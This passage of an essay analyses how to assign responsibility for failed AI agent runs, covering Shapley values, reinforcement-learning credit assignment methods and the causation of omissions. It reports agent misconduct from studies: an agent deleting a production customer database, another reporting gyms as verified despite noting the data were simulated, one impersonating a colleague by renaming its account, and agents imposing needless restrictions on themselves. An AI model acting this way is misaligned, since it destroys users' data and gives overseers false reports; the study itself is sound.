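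- **Read:** The agent has read the configuration file. It can identify the database correctly and succeed, or mistake it for the test one and move to *Mistaken*.
- **Mistaken:** It can delete the data and fail, or list the tables and move to *Listed*.
- **Listed:** It can see the customer records. It can stop and succeed, or delete the data anyway and fail.

The actual run goes from *Read* to *Mistaken* to the loss of the data, and never visits *Listed*. Suppose we add the states to a coalition one at a time. The table gives the state that first makes success certain in each order:

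| Order of joining | Optimistic game | Pessimistic game |
|---|---|---|
| Read, Mistaken, Listed | Read | Read |
| Read, Listed, Mistaken | Read | Read |
| Mistaken, Read, Listed | Mistaken | Read |
| Mistaken, Listed, Read | Mistaken | Listed |
| Listed, Read, Mistaken | Read | Read |
| Listed, Mistaken, Read | Mistaken | Mistaken |

*Read* can always prevent the loss by itself. *Mistaken* can also prevent it alone in the optimistic game, because we assume the agent will stop once it lists the tables. In the pessimistic game, we assume the agent would delete the data anyway, so *Mistaken* can prevent the loss only if *Listed* is also in the coalition. The optimistic shares are therefore 1/2 for *Read*, 1/2 for *Mistaken* and 0 for *Listed*, and the pessimistic shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

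It's odd that *Listed* gets any responsibility, since the agent was never there. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) has an example with the same numbers. Rebeca fits ordinary glass instead of rock-proof glass, and Ada breaks the window with a rock. Julia might have thrown one if Ada hadn't. Rebeca gets 2/3 of the responsibility, and Ada and Julia get 1/6 each. Julia's share reflects her power to help prevent the damage, not anything she did. That could help someone decide where a system needs safeguards, but it is a poor description of who broke the window.

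Fixing the agent's choice at each state avoids the problem of the agent correcting its mistake and then repeating the old command anyway. If the agent identifies the database correctly, it never reaches *Mistaken*, so the deletion recorded there no longer applies.

But the same step can occur in different states. In case B, the agent types the amount in one state if the account number is wrong and in another if it is right. Once the account number is wrong, no amount can make the payment correct, so in the optimistic game the wrong account number gets all the responsibility, as it does with value drops. In the pessimistic game, the state where the agent types the account number gets 1/2, and the unvisited state where the account number is right and only the amount is missing gets the other 1/2. The actual second error gets nothing. If we treat the two states where the agent types an amount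 as one player, that player gets 1/2, as in the ordinary Shapley value.

### How hard the shares are to compute

With a hundred steps there are $2^{100}$ possible coalitions, too many to check individually. The optimistic game is easier to compute when the goal is to avoid a bad state or reach a good one, because every responsible state could then have saved the run by itself, and all of them get the same share. A computer can find these states quickly even in a large graph, but because the shares are equal, the result is only a list of responsible states.

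*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* gives a fast way to find the responsible states in the optimistic game when the goal requires something to keep happening, such as a server always returning to its ready state. For these goals, the states' shares of responsibility can differ, and no fast way to compute them is known. The pessimistic game is hard even for simple goals. Deciding whether a state has any responsibility is NP-complete, and computing its exact share is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast method.

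The calculation is hard mainly because of the number of players, not the size of the graph, so grouping many states into a few players makes it practical. The 2025 paper also describes an algorithm that starts with large groups and splits only those that affect the outcome. It can be several orders of magnitude faster in large models with few responsible states. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) uses random sampling to approximate the shares in larger models.

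All of this assumes that we know which moves are available in every state and where they lead. Engineers may know this for a communication protocol, but they rarely do for a language-model agent that can type any command into a computer. For such an agent, they would in practice have to estimate the value of each coalition from replays.

### Whether the shares should add up to one

If we have a fixed amount to divide, the shares need to add up to it. Suppose a company wants to charge a $10,000 loss in case A to the teams that maintain the agent's backup and deletion tools. Each tool has a degree of responsibility of 1, so charging by degree would bill the teams $20,000 in total, while charging by Shapley value would bill each team $5,000. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes a way to train teams of language-model agents, lists other advantages of the Shapley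 value: it gives equal credit to players who contribute equally and none to irrelevant players.

Shapley values divide a fixed total, so each share depends on how many others there are. In Chockler and Halpern's elections, each winning voter has a Shapley value of 1/6 when the vote is 6–5 and 1/11 when it is 11–0. Each winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1 at 6–5 and 1/6 at 11–0, which shows much more clearly how far the result was from depending on one vote. However, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree "does not act like probability at all".

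Shares also depend on how we divide the run into steps. If the agent in case A needed two commands to delete the table, and correcting either would have saved it, the share for turning off the backups would be 1/3 instead of 1/2, though its degree of responsibility would still be 1. If we treat *Mistaken* and *Listed* as one player in the pessimistic game, the share of *Read* falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the agent's options are the same. An agent's log can record the same work as one step or five, so this is a serious problem for any report that gives percentages.

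*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* gives players shares of responsibility that normally add up to 1, but the shares are all 0 if the players together couldn't have made sure of avoiding the outcome. This would happen with an agent given an impossible task. The paper also restricts comparisons to players within one game, so a step with a 40% share in one run isn't necessarily twice as responsible as a step with a 20% share in another.

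I think shares that add up to one are right for dividing costs but a poor way to explain a failure. An engineer would learn more from a list of the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented it. In case A, the list has two entries, because either leaving the backups on or not deleting the table would have been enough. In case B, it has one, because the account number and the amount both needed correcting.

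## Credit assignment methods used as explanations

An agent trained with rewards may make hundreds of decisions and receive a single reward at the end. A learning algorithm can improve the agent's policy only if it identifies which decisions earned that reward. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects several later descriptions, one of which defines the problem as determining how much previous actions contributed to an observed outcome. Engineers want to know almost the same thing about a failed run, so the credit assigned to each action can look like an explanation.

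Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers still haven't agreed on what credit is mathematically. The obvious candidate is the action value, the expected return after taking an action. But in their simplest example, the agent's first move alone determines whether it reaches the reward. After a good first move, every later action has the highest possible value, though none of them matters. The advantage corrects this by subtracting the value the agent had before it acted, so the later actions get zero. (Luck aside, a value drop is the advantage with its sign reversed.)

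### A key at step 3 and a door at step 90

Suppose an agent in a game picks up a key at step 3 with probability 0.5. At step 50 it goes left or right around a pillar, and the choice affects nothing else. At step 90 it reaches a locked door. If it has the key, it opens the door with probability 0.8. Opening the door earns a reward of 1, and leaving it shut earns 0. The agent's chance of success is therefore 0.4 at the start and 0.8 once it has the key. In the run we want to explain, it picks up the key, goes left around the pillar and opens the door.

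The most common method gives each action the discounted return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, using the key gets a credit of 1, going left gets 0.67 and picking up the key gets 0.42. At $\gamma = 0.9$, picking up the key gets 0.0001. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, objects that time is an imperfect proxy for relevance. If every action in a sequence is necessary for the outcome, they should all get equal credit.

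Discounting gives little information about the steps of a single run, but it works better over many runs. The agent goes left as often in successful runs as in failed ones, so going left and going right have the same average return. Picking up the key has a higher average return than leaving it. A learning algorithm can discover this by comparing the averages, but a longer delay before the reward makes the difference smaller, so the algorithm needs more runs to detect it.

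Eligibility traces let an algorithm learn during a run instead of waiting for it to end. Each state $s$ has a trace $e(s)$, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and then fades:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s_t = s], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s).$$

The term $\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ measures how much better the result of a step was than $V$ predicted, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the trace fades. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the trace from step 3 has faded to 0.00004 by the time the agent opens the door. After enough runs, however, $V$ is higher for states in which the agent has the key, so the positive $\delta_t$ occurs at step 3, when the trace is still fresh. The method therefore gives the key almost no credit early in training and a lot of credit later,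 although the key does the same thing in every run.

### Redistributing the return

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced RUDDER in 2019 to remove the delay itself. They train a neural network $g$ to predict the final return from the part of the run it has read so far. Each step's credit is the change in that prediction:

$$\tilde r_t = g(h_t) - g(h_{t-1}).$$

With perfect predictions, picking up the key gets 0.4 credit, going left gets 0 and using the key gets 0.2. The other 0.4 is the network's prediction before the first step. If the agent instead walks past the key and fails, step 3 gets −0.4 and the later steps get 0. The discounted return gives every step of that failed run 0 credit because there was no reward to discount.

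A perfect RUDDER would therefore need only recorded runs to reproduce the value drops that Shen and colleagues measured by restarting agents. In practice, the credit also depends on what the network's memory stores. Suppose that by step 60, when the agent looks in its bag, it no longer stores the fact that the agent has the key. The prediction falls during the walk and jumps when the key reappears, so looking in the bag gets credit for opening the door, even though it did not help.

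Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, divide the return more directly. They look for step rewards $\hat r_t$ that add up to the total reward $R(\tau)$ of each run $\tau$, minimising

$$\sum_{\tau} \Bigl(\sum_t \hat r_t - R(\tau)\Bigr)^2.$$

This condition doesn't determine the credit. In our game, picking up the key can get any credit $x$, provided that using it gets $1-x$ and failing to use it gets $-x$. The step rewards then add up correctly in every run, whether $x$ is 0, 0.4 or 1.

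Dividing the total reward poorly among the steps does limited harm in training. Liu and colleagues add a term for whatever the step rewards fail to predict, so on average the agent still learns in the right direction. Their division sped up learning on simulated movement tasks where the agent saw only the total reward at the end. But the added term doesn't correct the step rewards themselves, so any errors remain when someone reads them as an explanation.

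### Credit in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, works backwards from what happened. Given that the agent ended up in situation $y$, how likely is it that it took action $a$ in the earlier state $s$? The method compares this probability, written $h(a \mid s, y)$, with the probability under the agent's policy:

$$c(s,a,y) = \frac{h(a \mid s, y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

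If we know only that the door opened, the agent must have picked up the key, which it does half the time overall, so picking up the key gets a credit of $1/0.5 - 1 = 1$. Using the key gets $1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25$. Going left around the pillar gets 0 because the agent's route doesn't affect the chance that the door opens. The formula also assigns credit to actions the agent didn't take, such as leaving the key, which gets −1.

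Schubert tested the method on small tasks, including a simplified version of Pong. He found that the hindsight probabilities were hard to learn because they depend on the policy, which keeps changing during training. When he supplied the exact probabilities, the method could significantly outperform ordinary time-based credit on all the tasks.

The original method sets $y$ to a later state, which causes trouble if that state records irrelevant actions. Suppose the agent leaves a footprint to the left of the pillar. From the footprint we can tell that it went left, so going left gets $1/0.5 - 1 = 1$, as much as picking up the key. This would be a severe problem for a language-model agent whose text contains a record of everything it has done. Meulemans and colleagues addressed it in 2023 with counterfactual contribution analysis, which replaces the state with a rewarding outcome $u$, such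 as the door opening:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{\Pr(u \mid s, a)}{\Pr(u \mid s)} - 1.$$

The footprint is then no longer part of the calculation. The method compares how often the outcome follows an action with how often it follows the agent's usual behaviour. Despite its name, it doesn't work out what would have happened in this particular run.

| Method | Picking up the key | Going left | Using the key |
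|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Eligibility trace, first success ($\lambda = 0.9$) | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 1 |
| RUDDER, perfect predictions | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hindsight credit, state with footprint | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual contribution | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying each credit in the last row by the agent's chance of success just before the step gives RUDDER's credits: $1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$ and $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$.

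### EDGE and StateMask

These methods were built to train agents. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues set out to explain agents that were already trained. Their tool collects many runs of one agent and fits a statistical model that predicts the final reward. The model ends in a linear regression with one weight per time step, and a large weight marks an important step. By default, the weights are the same for every run. This suits games where events happen at similar times in each run, but if our agent found the key at step 3 in one run and step 30 in another, no single weight could represent finding it. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the steps in a given run that correlate strongly with the important ones.

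To test whether the marked steps matter, they take the longest unbroken stretch among a run's top-ranked steps. They replay the run up to that stretch, force random actions throughout it, and let the agent finish the game. If the stretch covers a fraction $p_l$ of the run, and the reward changes by a fraction $p_d$ of the largest possible change, the fidelity score is

$$\log p_l - \log p_d.$$

A lower score is better. If random actions change the reward by half the maximum, the score is −2.3 when the stretch covers 5% of the run and −0.9 when it covers 20%. *EDGE* scored best on Pong and two games between simulated humanoids. But the test suits delayed effects poorly, because steps 3 and 90 aren't adjacent, and a longer stretch elsewhere would exclude both.

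In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues used their method to find the 30 steps that were most often important in 2,000 games the agent had won, then forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points. Steps chosen by four other methods lowered it by 20 to 30 points, and RUDDER's steps lowered it least. In one of the humanoid games, the methods' results were much closer, with falls of 29 to 35 points.

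Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *StateMask* that a statistical model of this kind works poorly on long runs. They train a second network, the mask, to replace the agent's actions with random ones at as many steps as possible while keeping the agent's expected reward the same. The steps it leaves unchanged are the important ones. Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most.

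Cheng and colleagues attacked 10% of an agent's steps, using different methods to choose them. Attacking the steps chosen by *StateMask* lowered the win rate in Pong by 85 points, compared with 63 for *EDGE*. In DouDizhu, a card game with long runs, the drops were 30 points for *StateMask* and 0.25 for *EDGE*. Choosing the steps where the agent's value was highest lowered the Pong win rate by only 0.4 points. A high value means that the agent is doing well, whatever it does next. Choosing steps by the gap between the best action and the average one, a measure related to the advantage, lowered the win rate by 36 points.

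These are good tests of where an agent's skill matters, but in a failed run, a random action can change the result only if it happens to be better than what the agent did. *EDGE* and *StateMask* also tried to repair their agents at the important steps, but in the games in their main tables the gains were only 1.2 to 2.9 points for *EDGE* and 0.5 to 2.4 for *StateMask*. Well-trained agents may leave little to repair, but making an agent worse at a step is clearly much easier than making it better.

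In a lost game of Pong, *EDGE* marks the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent was out of position. If so, the mistake was probably in the earlier moves that put it there, which *EDGE* did not mark.

*StateMask* also has trouble with backups. If the agent passes two keys and needs only one, the mask can randomise the action at either key but not at both, so which key looks important may depend on how training went. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the mask may miss a helpful step and a harmful one whose effects cancel out. In their study of 41 people, 71% preferred *StateMask*'s explanations of a near-optimal agent. Participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, so this is evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were correct.

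*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) uses a technique from software debugging to compare the agent's decisions with a simple default action instead of a random one. *RICE* (2024) reports fidelity similar to that of *StateMask* with much faster training, and uses the important steps to improve agents that have stopped learning. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the approach to teams of agents.

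### Credit from language models

More recent work uses what a language model already knows. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, give a finished run to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ask which earlier events explain each later one, with a weight for each. They call this an explanatory world model. If an event $p$ holds an amount $m$ of reward, each event $c$ that explains it receives

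$$m_c = m\,\frac{w_{p,c}}{\sum_{c'} w_{p,c'}}.$$

They then repeat the process for the events that received reward. The total stays the same, and distance in time no longer matters.

The number of rounds, which the researcher chooses, can determine whether an early enabling step or a later one gets the credit. Suppose the model attributes the reward to using the key at step 90, and the use of the key to picking it up at step 3. After one round, step 90 has all the credit, and after a second round all of it has moved to step 3. In an example from Crafter, a survival game, the first round gave credit for obtaining wood, a sword and stone, and only the second reached the earlier steps of placing a table and making a pickaxe.

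This worked well as a training method. When agents in Crafter received their whole reward at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps, those trained with explanations earned about twice as much as those trained with LaRe, another method based on a language model. In WordCraft, where agents combine items into new ones, all the methods solved the easy version, but on the hard version only the explanations came close to an oracle with access to the true recipes. That suggests the model often identified the right dependencies. But WordCraft is based on a published game, so many of the recipes may have been in Claude's training data. The weights it assigns could be much less reliable for a company's unfamiliar software.

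Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get a score for each step without asking a model to explain anything. They compare a language model after reinforcement learning, $\pi^*$, with a reference version from before that training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Such training usually rewards success while penalising the model for moving far from the reference. The best policy under that trade-off makes each action more or less likely according to its value, $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives what they call the progress advantage:

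$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the reference model picks up the key half the time, and having the key gives it a 0.8 chance of success, which training doesn't change. With $\beta = 0.4$, ideal training raises the probability of picking up the key to 88%. The progress advantage is then 0.23 for picking up the key and −0.57 for leaving it, and both scores are available at step 3, without waiting for step 90.

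Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight attempts at each task. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 54.7% for a typical attempt to 62.1%. They also tried the score on the Who&When runs, naming the lowest-scoring step as the error. On the hand-crafted runs it came close to AgenTracer, a model trained for that task, though the task remained hard for every method. They judged the results against the labelled steps, but when Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents, their results gave reason to doubt that labels show where a run lost its chance of success.

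The formula also assumes that training reached the ideal policy, which Oh and colleagues admit is barely falsifiable, and that we have the right reference model. They trained a small model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. They chose a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points when they used an earlier version of the model as a stand-in. Developers rarely release the true reference. If the stand-in is too different, a step can score badly just because training changed how the model writes.

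Since the progress advantage doesn't depend on how the run ended, it is closer to a measure of fault than of causation. Deleting a table without checking its contents may get a low score even if the table turns out to be empty. In a failed run, the lowest-scoring step may be a bad choice that didn't contribute to the failure.

### From credit to responsibility

Credit assignment is meant to improve a policy on average, but an action that is good on average can still cause a particular failure. Suppose a shortcut over a bridge succeeds 99% of the time and the long way round 90%. The agent takes the shortcut and the bridge collapses. If the long way would have worked, taking the shortcut caused this failure. But a good learning algorithm should continue to favour the shortcut, and over many runs it will give that choice positive credit.

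Like value drops, credit doesn't show the importance of an action that the agent always takes. If the agent always picked up the key, hindsight credit and RUDDER would both give that step 0, even though the door would have stayed shut without the key. This is sensible for training, because encouraging the action further would gain nothing.

Like value drops, credit is unreliable in cases of preemption. If the agent would certainly have picked up a second key at step 40 after missing the first, picking up the first key gets no credit, even though the agent used it to open the door.

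Credit and responsibility agree when the estimate is accurate and undiscounted, the agent might really have acted otherwise, no backup would have produced the same outcome, and chance after the step didn't decide the result. In our original run, picking up the key and using it are both but-for causes and both get positive credit from RUDDER, while going left is not a cause and gets none. The sizes still differ, since both actions have degree of responsibility 1 but their credits are 0.4 and 0.2. Credit can help us find possible causes, and we can then check each one by replaying the run with a different action at that step.

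None of this explains why the agent picked up the key. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making (Abstract Reprint)* (Nashed, Mahmud et al., 2026) addresses that question with structural causal models that treat the agent's action as the outcome to explain. Its algorithm, MeanRESP, estimates how responsible different factors were for the choice, and participants in user studies strongly preferred MeanRESP's explanations to those from other systems. In the database example, a method of this kind could trace the agent's conclusion at step 2 to a misleading line in the configuration file, whereas credit assignment could show only that the conclusion made the outcome worse.

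## Failures to act

Credit assignment scores the steps that an agent took. In the database example, the agent also failed to list the tables, ask its user or stop before the deletion, and any of these steps could have saved the data. Such failures are common. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as long-term personal assistants, attributes 21.3% of the problems in its runs to agents that failed to take or adjust an available action, and another 18.9% to restrictions that the agents imposed on themselves.

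### When an omission happens

The deletion happens at step 4, but the agent's failure to check the database is harder to date. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, says that an omission occurs if no event of a certain type happens during some period, and that the context determines the period. Here the period runs from step 1, when the agent read the configuration file, to the moment before the deletion. We could place the failure at the first opportunity to check, at the last one, or across the whole period. In a long trajectory, the first and last opportunities may be hundreds of steps apart.

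We also have to say what the agent should have done instead. "Not checking" could mean not listing the tables or not asking the user. If the user would have approved the deletion without reading the question, asking wouldn't have saved the data, but listing the tables might have. *The Absent Relata Problem* (Botterill and Lavelle, 2013) recommends an approach to absences based on contrastive explanation, which means explaining why one thing happened rather than another.

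A request can show at which turn an omission happened. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts an omission on any turn where the agent is asked for a step it is able to take but doesn't validly carry it out. An agent that stops too early is harder to label, because the missing action would come after the last step in the log. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), language models had to give the number of the first step that went wrong. The software recorded any number outside the run as no answer and didn't keep the original, so nobody can tell how many of those answers correctly pointed to the missing action.

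### The unwatered plant

Philosophers usually discuss omissions with an example about a plant. In *Causing and Nothingness* (Beebee, 2004), Flora regularly waters her neighbour's orchids, then stops, and they die. Most people would say that her failure to water them caused their death. But the orchids would also have survived if another neighbour or a stranger on the other side of the world had watered them, or if an accident had spilled water on them. The but-for test therefore counts the absence of each of these events as a cause too.

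The same is true of an agent's run. The agent could have avoided losing the customers' data in endless ways, such as crashing at step 3, changing its own password and locking itself out, or spending the afternoon working on an unrelated task.

One response is to accept that all these absences are causes. McGrath reports that Lewis took this view and thought we leave most of them out because mentioning them would be irrelevant or misleading. In McGrath's own example, Alice's plant dies because Barry, who promised her he would water it, doesn't. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of the plant, doesn't water it either. McGrath objects that Alice, if asked, would sincerely deny that Carlos caused the plant's death, which is more than leaving him out.

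Beebee takes the opposite view, that omissions never cause anything. She thinks causation relates events, and a failure to water isn't an event. She still thinks the orchids died *because* Flora didn't water them, since we learn from this what was missing from the history of their death and how things would have gone otherwise. McGrath objects that Carlos's failure would then explain the death of Alice's plant just as well as Barry's failure does. Beebee accepts that both explanations are true, but says that only one is adequate for someone who wants to know whom to blame.

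An engineer reporting on a failed run needs a rule for choosing which omissions to include, regardless of whether omissions are causes or only explanations.

### Departures from a norm

McGrath proposes that an omission is a cause if the missing action would normally have prevented the outcome. By "normally" she means that the action was supposed to happen by some standard that applies to the situation. The standard can come from a promise, the design of an alarm clock, the function of a heart or a regular habit. Barry was supposed to water the plant and Carlos wasn't. The versions of Halpern's definition that he and Hitchcock developed to include normality give a similar answer, because it would be less normal for Carlos to fly in from Australia and water a stranger's plant.

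Predicting what will happen isn't enough to set the standard. McGrath imagines Larry, a habitual liar who promises to water people's plants because he enjoys seeing them die. Nobody who knows Larry would expect him to turn up, yet his failure to water a plant still causes its death. Beebee makes a similar point about a man who ignores his dog's eye disease until the dog goes blind. We blame the blindness on his neglect even if he has always been a terrible owner.

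If an agent never checks a database before deleting it, its failure to check is normal compared with its own habits, but not compared with an instruction to confirm destructive commands or with ordinary good practice.

The main objection to this approach is that it makes causation depend on norms. Beebee considers a drug company that doesn't warn patients about a side effect. Two people could agree on everything the drug did and what a warning would have prevented, but disagree about whether the company should have foreseen the danger. On the norm-based view, they would also disagree about whether the failure to warn caused the injuries. Habits are no more definite than norms. If Flora always gives up her favours after about a month, it isn't clear whether stopping after thirty days is normal for her.

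Suppose two companies run the same agent and lose their data in the same way, but only one has a written rule that agents must ask before deleting anything. If no other standard applies, the failure to ask caused the loss at that company but not at the other, although the agent did exactly the same things at both. A company that deleted such rules could therefore have fewer causes to list in future incident reports, even if its agents behaved no differently.

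McGrath replies that norms needn't depend on human purposes. Rain is supposed to come in April, and its absence could kill plants in a world without people. This answers the worry that there would be no causation without us, but it doesn't help much with the case of the two companies. Her account also requires only one standard to apply, and an agent may be subject to dozens.

The objection is a good reason to keep norms out of the causal claim when we analyse a run. Whether listing the tables would have saved the data doesn't depend on any norm. We need a norm to judge whether the agent *should* have listed them, and therefore whether the omission was a fault, and we can name the standard we use in the report.

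### Not checking, not asking, not stopping

Wang and colleagues looked for missed opportunities in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. These counts also come from a language model, but the gap between 68 and 7 is so large that a fair number of mistakes would be unlikely to eliminate it.

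The same model found missing or incomplete verification in 44 of the runs, stopping too early in 22 and failure to ask for clarification in 12. A run could have several of these problems. Not all such omissions are faults. An agent that asked permission before every command would be of little use, so whether it should ask depends on how unclear the instructions are and how much damage a wrong guess could do. An agent should check more carefully before deleting a database than before reading a file.

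If an agent makes an early error, each later step that doesn't repair it is also an omission. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. We could count the same behavior as 81 failures to check who had received the message or as one long failure.

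### Five chances to catch the error

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making an error early in its run, and will succeed if it doesn't. If it does make the error, it gets five opportunities to notice, and noticing once is enough to save the run. In this run, the agent makes the error and misses all five opportunities.

The error and the five omissions all pass the but-for test, so each has degree of responsibility 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/6, because the run fails only if all six occur. If there had been just one chance to notice the error, its Shapley value would have been 1/2. The extra missed chances therefore make the same error look less important. If we count the five omissions as a single failure to check, the error's value goes back to 1/2.

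Value drops depend on how likely the agent was to notice. If it notices with probability $q$ at each chance, independently of the others, and $m$ chances remain, then its probability of success is $1-(1-q)^m$. Missing the next chance lowers this by

$$q(1-q)^{m-1}.$$

The table gives the share of the total loss at each point for three agents:

| | Never notices ($q=0$) | Notices 20% of the time | Notices 50% of the time |
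|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| First missed chance | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Second | 0% | 11% | 6% |
| Third | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Fourth | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| Fifth | 0% | 21% | 50% |

Each missed chance to catch the error lowers the run's chance of success by more than the one before, because fewer chances remain. The original error hardly matters for the agent that notices half the time, since it would almost certainly have caught it, but for the agent that never notices, failure was certain once it made the error.

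Using these figures to assign fault raises the problem of predictable faults again. The agent that never looks for errors gets no share for failing to look, while the careful agent gets almost all of its share for the same omission.

Real chances to catch an error are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that misses an error once may write its false conclusion in its notes and rely on it from then on. If missing the first chance made the agent certain to miss the other four, all of the loss after the error would come at the first missed chance. Wang and colleagues found something similar in the 34 runs where agents responded to a problem. The agents usually made a new plan or tried again, but they never fully removed the false belief or other faulty state behind the problem. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

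Failures to repair an error can fairly be counted in addition to the error itself, because the agent that made the error has a particular reason to correct it, much as the law sometimes requires people to remove a danger they have created. An agent that ignores five good opportunities to correct its error behaves worse than one whose error causes damage immediately.

### Failures that were still recoverable

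Giving up is an unusual omission because the agent may have done no damage before it stops. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied such failures in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the right state. They classify a failure as a harmful action if some step made the goal unreachable, and as an omission if the agent stopped while it could still reach the goal.

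To tell the two apart, they replayed each failed run up to every point in it and tested whether the correct database changes would still produce the right final state. This assumes an ideal continuation. They define the decisive step as the first one after which the correct changes no longer work, so the term refers to the step that makes success impossible, not the one with the largest value drop.

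Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step after which the task could no longer be completed. The proportion was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In the other 530 failures, someone could still have completed the task after the agent's last action. In one omission, from a smaller set of runs, the agent looked up the customer's details and handed the conversation to a human without making the required change to the reservation.

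An omission has no step that made the goal unreachable, so Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up. This is the handover to a human or, if there was none, the last step at which the agent used a tool. It is nearly always at or near the end of the run, so a rule that always picks the last step was right in 67% to 96% of failures in three smaller sets of runs where omissions were common. The rule couldn't be wrong on runs with only one action, which made up 14 of the 34 failures in one set.

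The advantage disappears when replay confirms the responsible step. In 38 such failures, Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that always named the first, middle or last step. The best rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing, which does this well only when runs are very short. On average, the confirmed step came 42% of the way through the run. There are too few cases to rank attribution methods, but the result strongly suggests that the last-step rule had succeeded because of the labelling convention.

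The convention also makes language models look worse at reading runs than they are. When Naagarajan and Streif asked GPT-4o to find the decisive step, it tended to choose an early cause. In 32 longer failures from one set, it chose one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the label only 6 times. They then told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, that the right answer for an omission was the point where the agent gave up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, but it still didn't beat the last-step rule on either set.

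The study recommends reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule that ignores the run's content. None of the methods it tested beat that rule on the three sets with many omissions. On Who&When, where the labels are spread more widely, several published systems did clearly better than such rules, so the study doesn't show that attribution is hopeless.

Omissions are hard even to detect, because a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. When Naagarajan and Streif gave Mistral-Small-24B whole conversations, it labeled 99% of them failures, including those that had succeeded. They got better results by measuring how far the agent's internal activity was from its activity in successful runs. This measure scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 79% of the time, compared with 64% for conversation length.

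### Looking for one culpable step

Many methods assume that each failure has a single source. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) says that a run may have hundreds of steps "while only one early decision introduces the error that ultimately causes task failure". In 530 of the 596 failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, no step made the goal unreachable, so if a single step was to blame for one of these failures, it must have been for some other reason.

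An early decision can still lead an agent to give up. In *OptionWorld*, an agent based on the model Qwen guessed that a record was missing and saved the instruction "retry after a companion entry". On day 24 it reported that it hadn't retried because no such entry had arrived. The goal may have been reachable throughout, but the saved instruction explains why the agent didn't pursue it. Restarting the agent from before and after it saved the instruction could show how much the instruction lowered its chance of success. Naagarajan and Streif's test can't detect this loss, because it replaces the agent with someone who makes all the right changes.

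The test also depends on how it defines what is reachable. It ignores the customer, who might have left in frustration before the agent corrected itself. It could also judge a recoverable task unrecoverable, if the listed changes no longer worked but a different set would have. Naagarajan and Streif applied the same idea to 198 failures by a coding agent and got very different results depending on the definition. They found that 7.6% were unrecoverable if the test was whether the code could still pass after the reference repair, and 52.4% if it was whether the reference patch could still be applied. The proportion also varied between agents and tasks, from none of 30 airline failures by one agent to 87% of 199 telecom failures by another.

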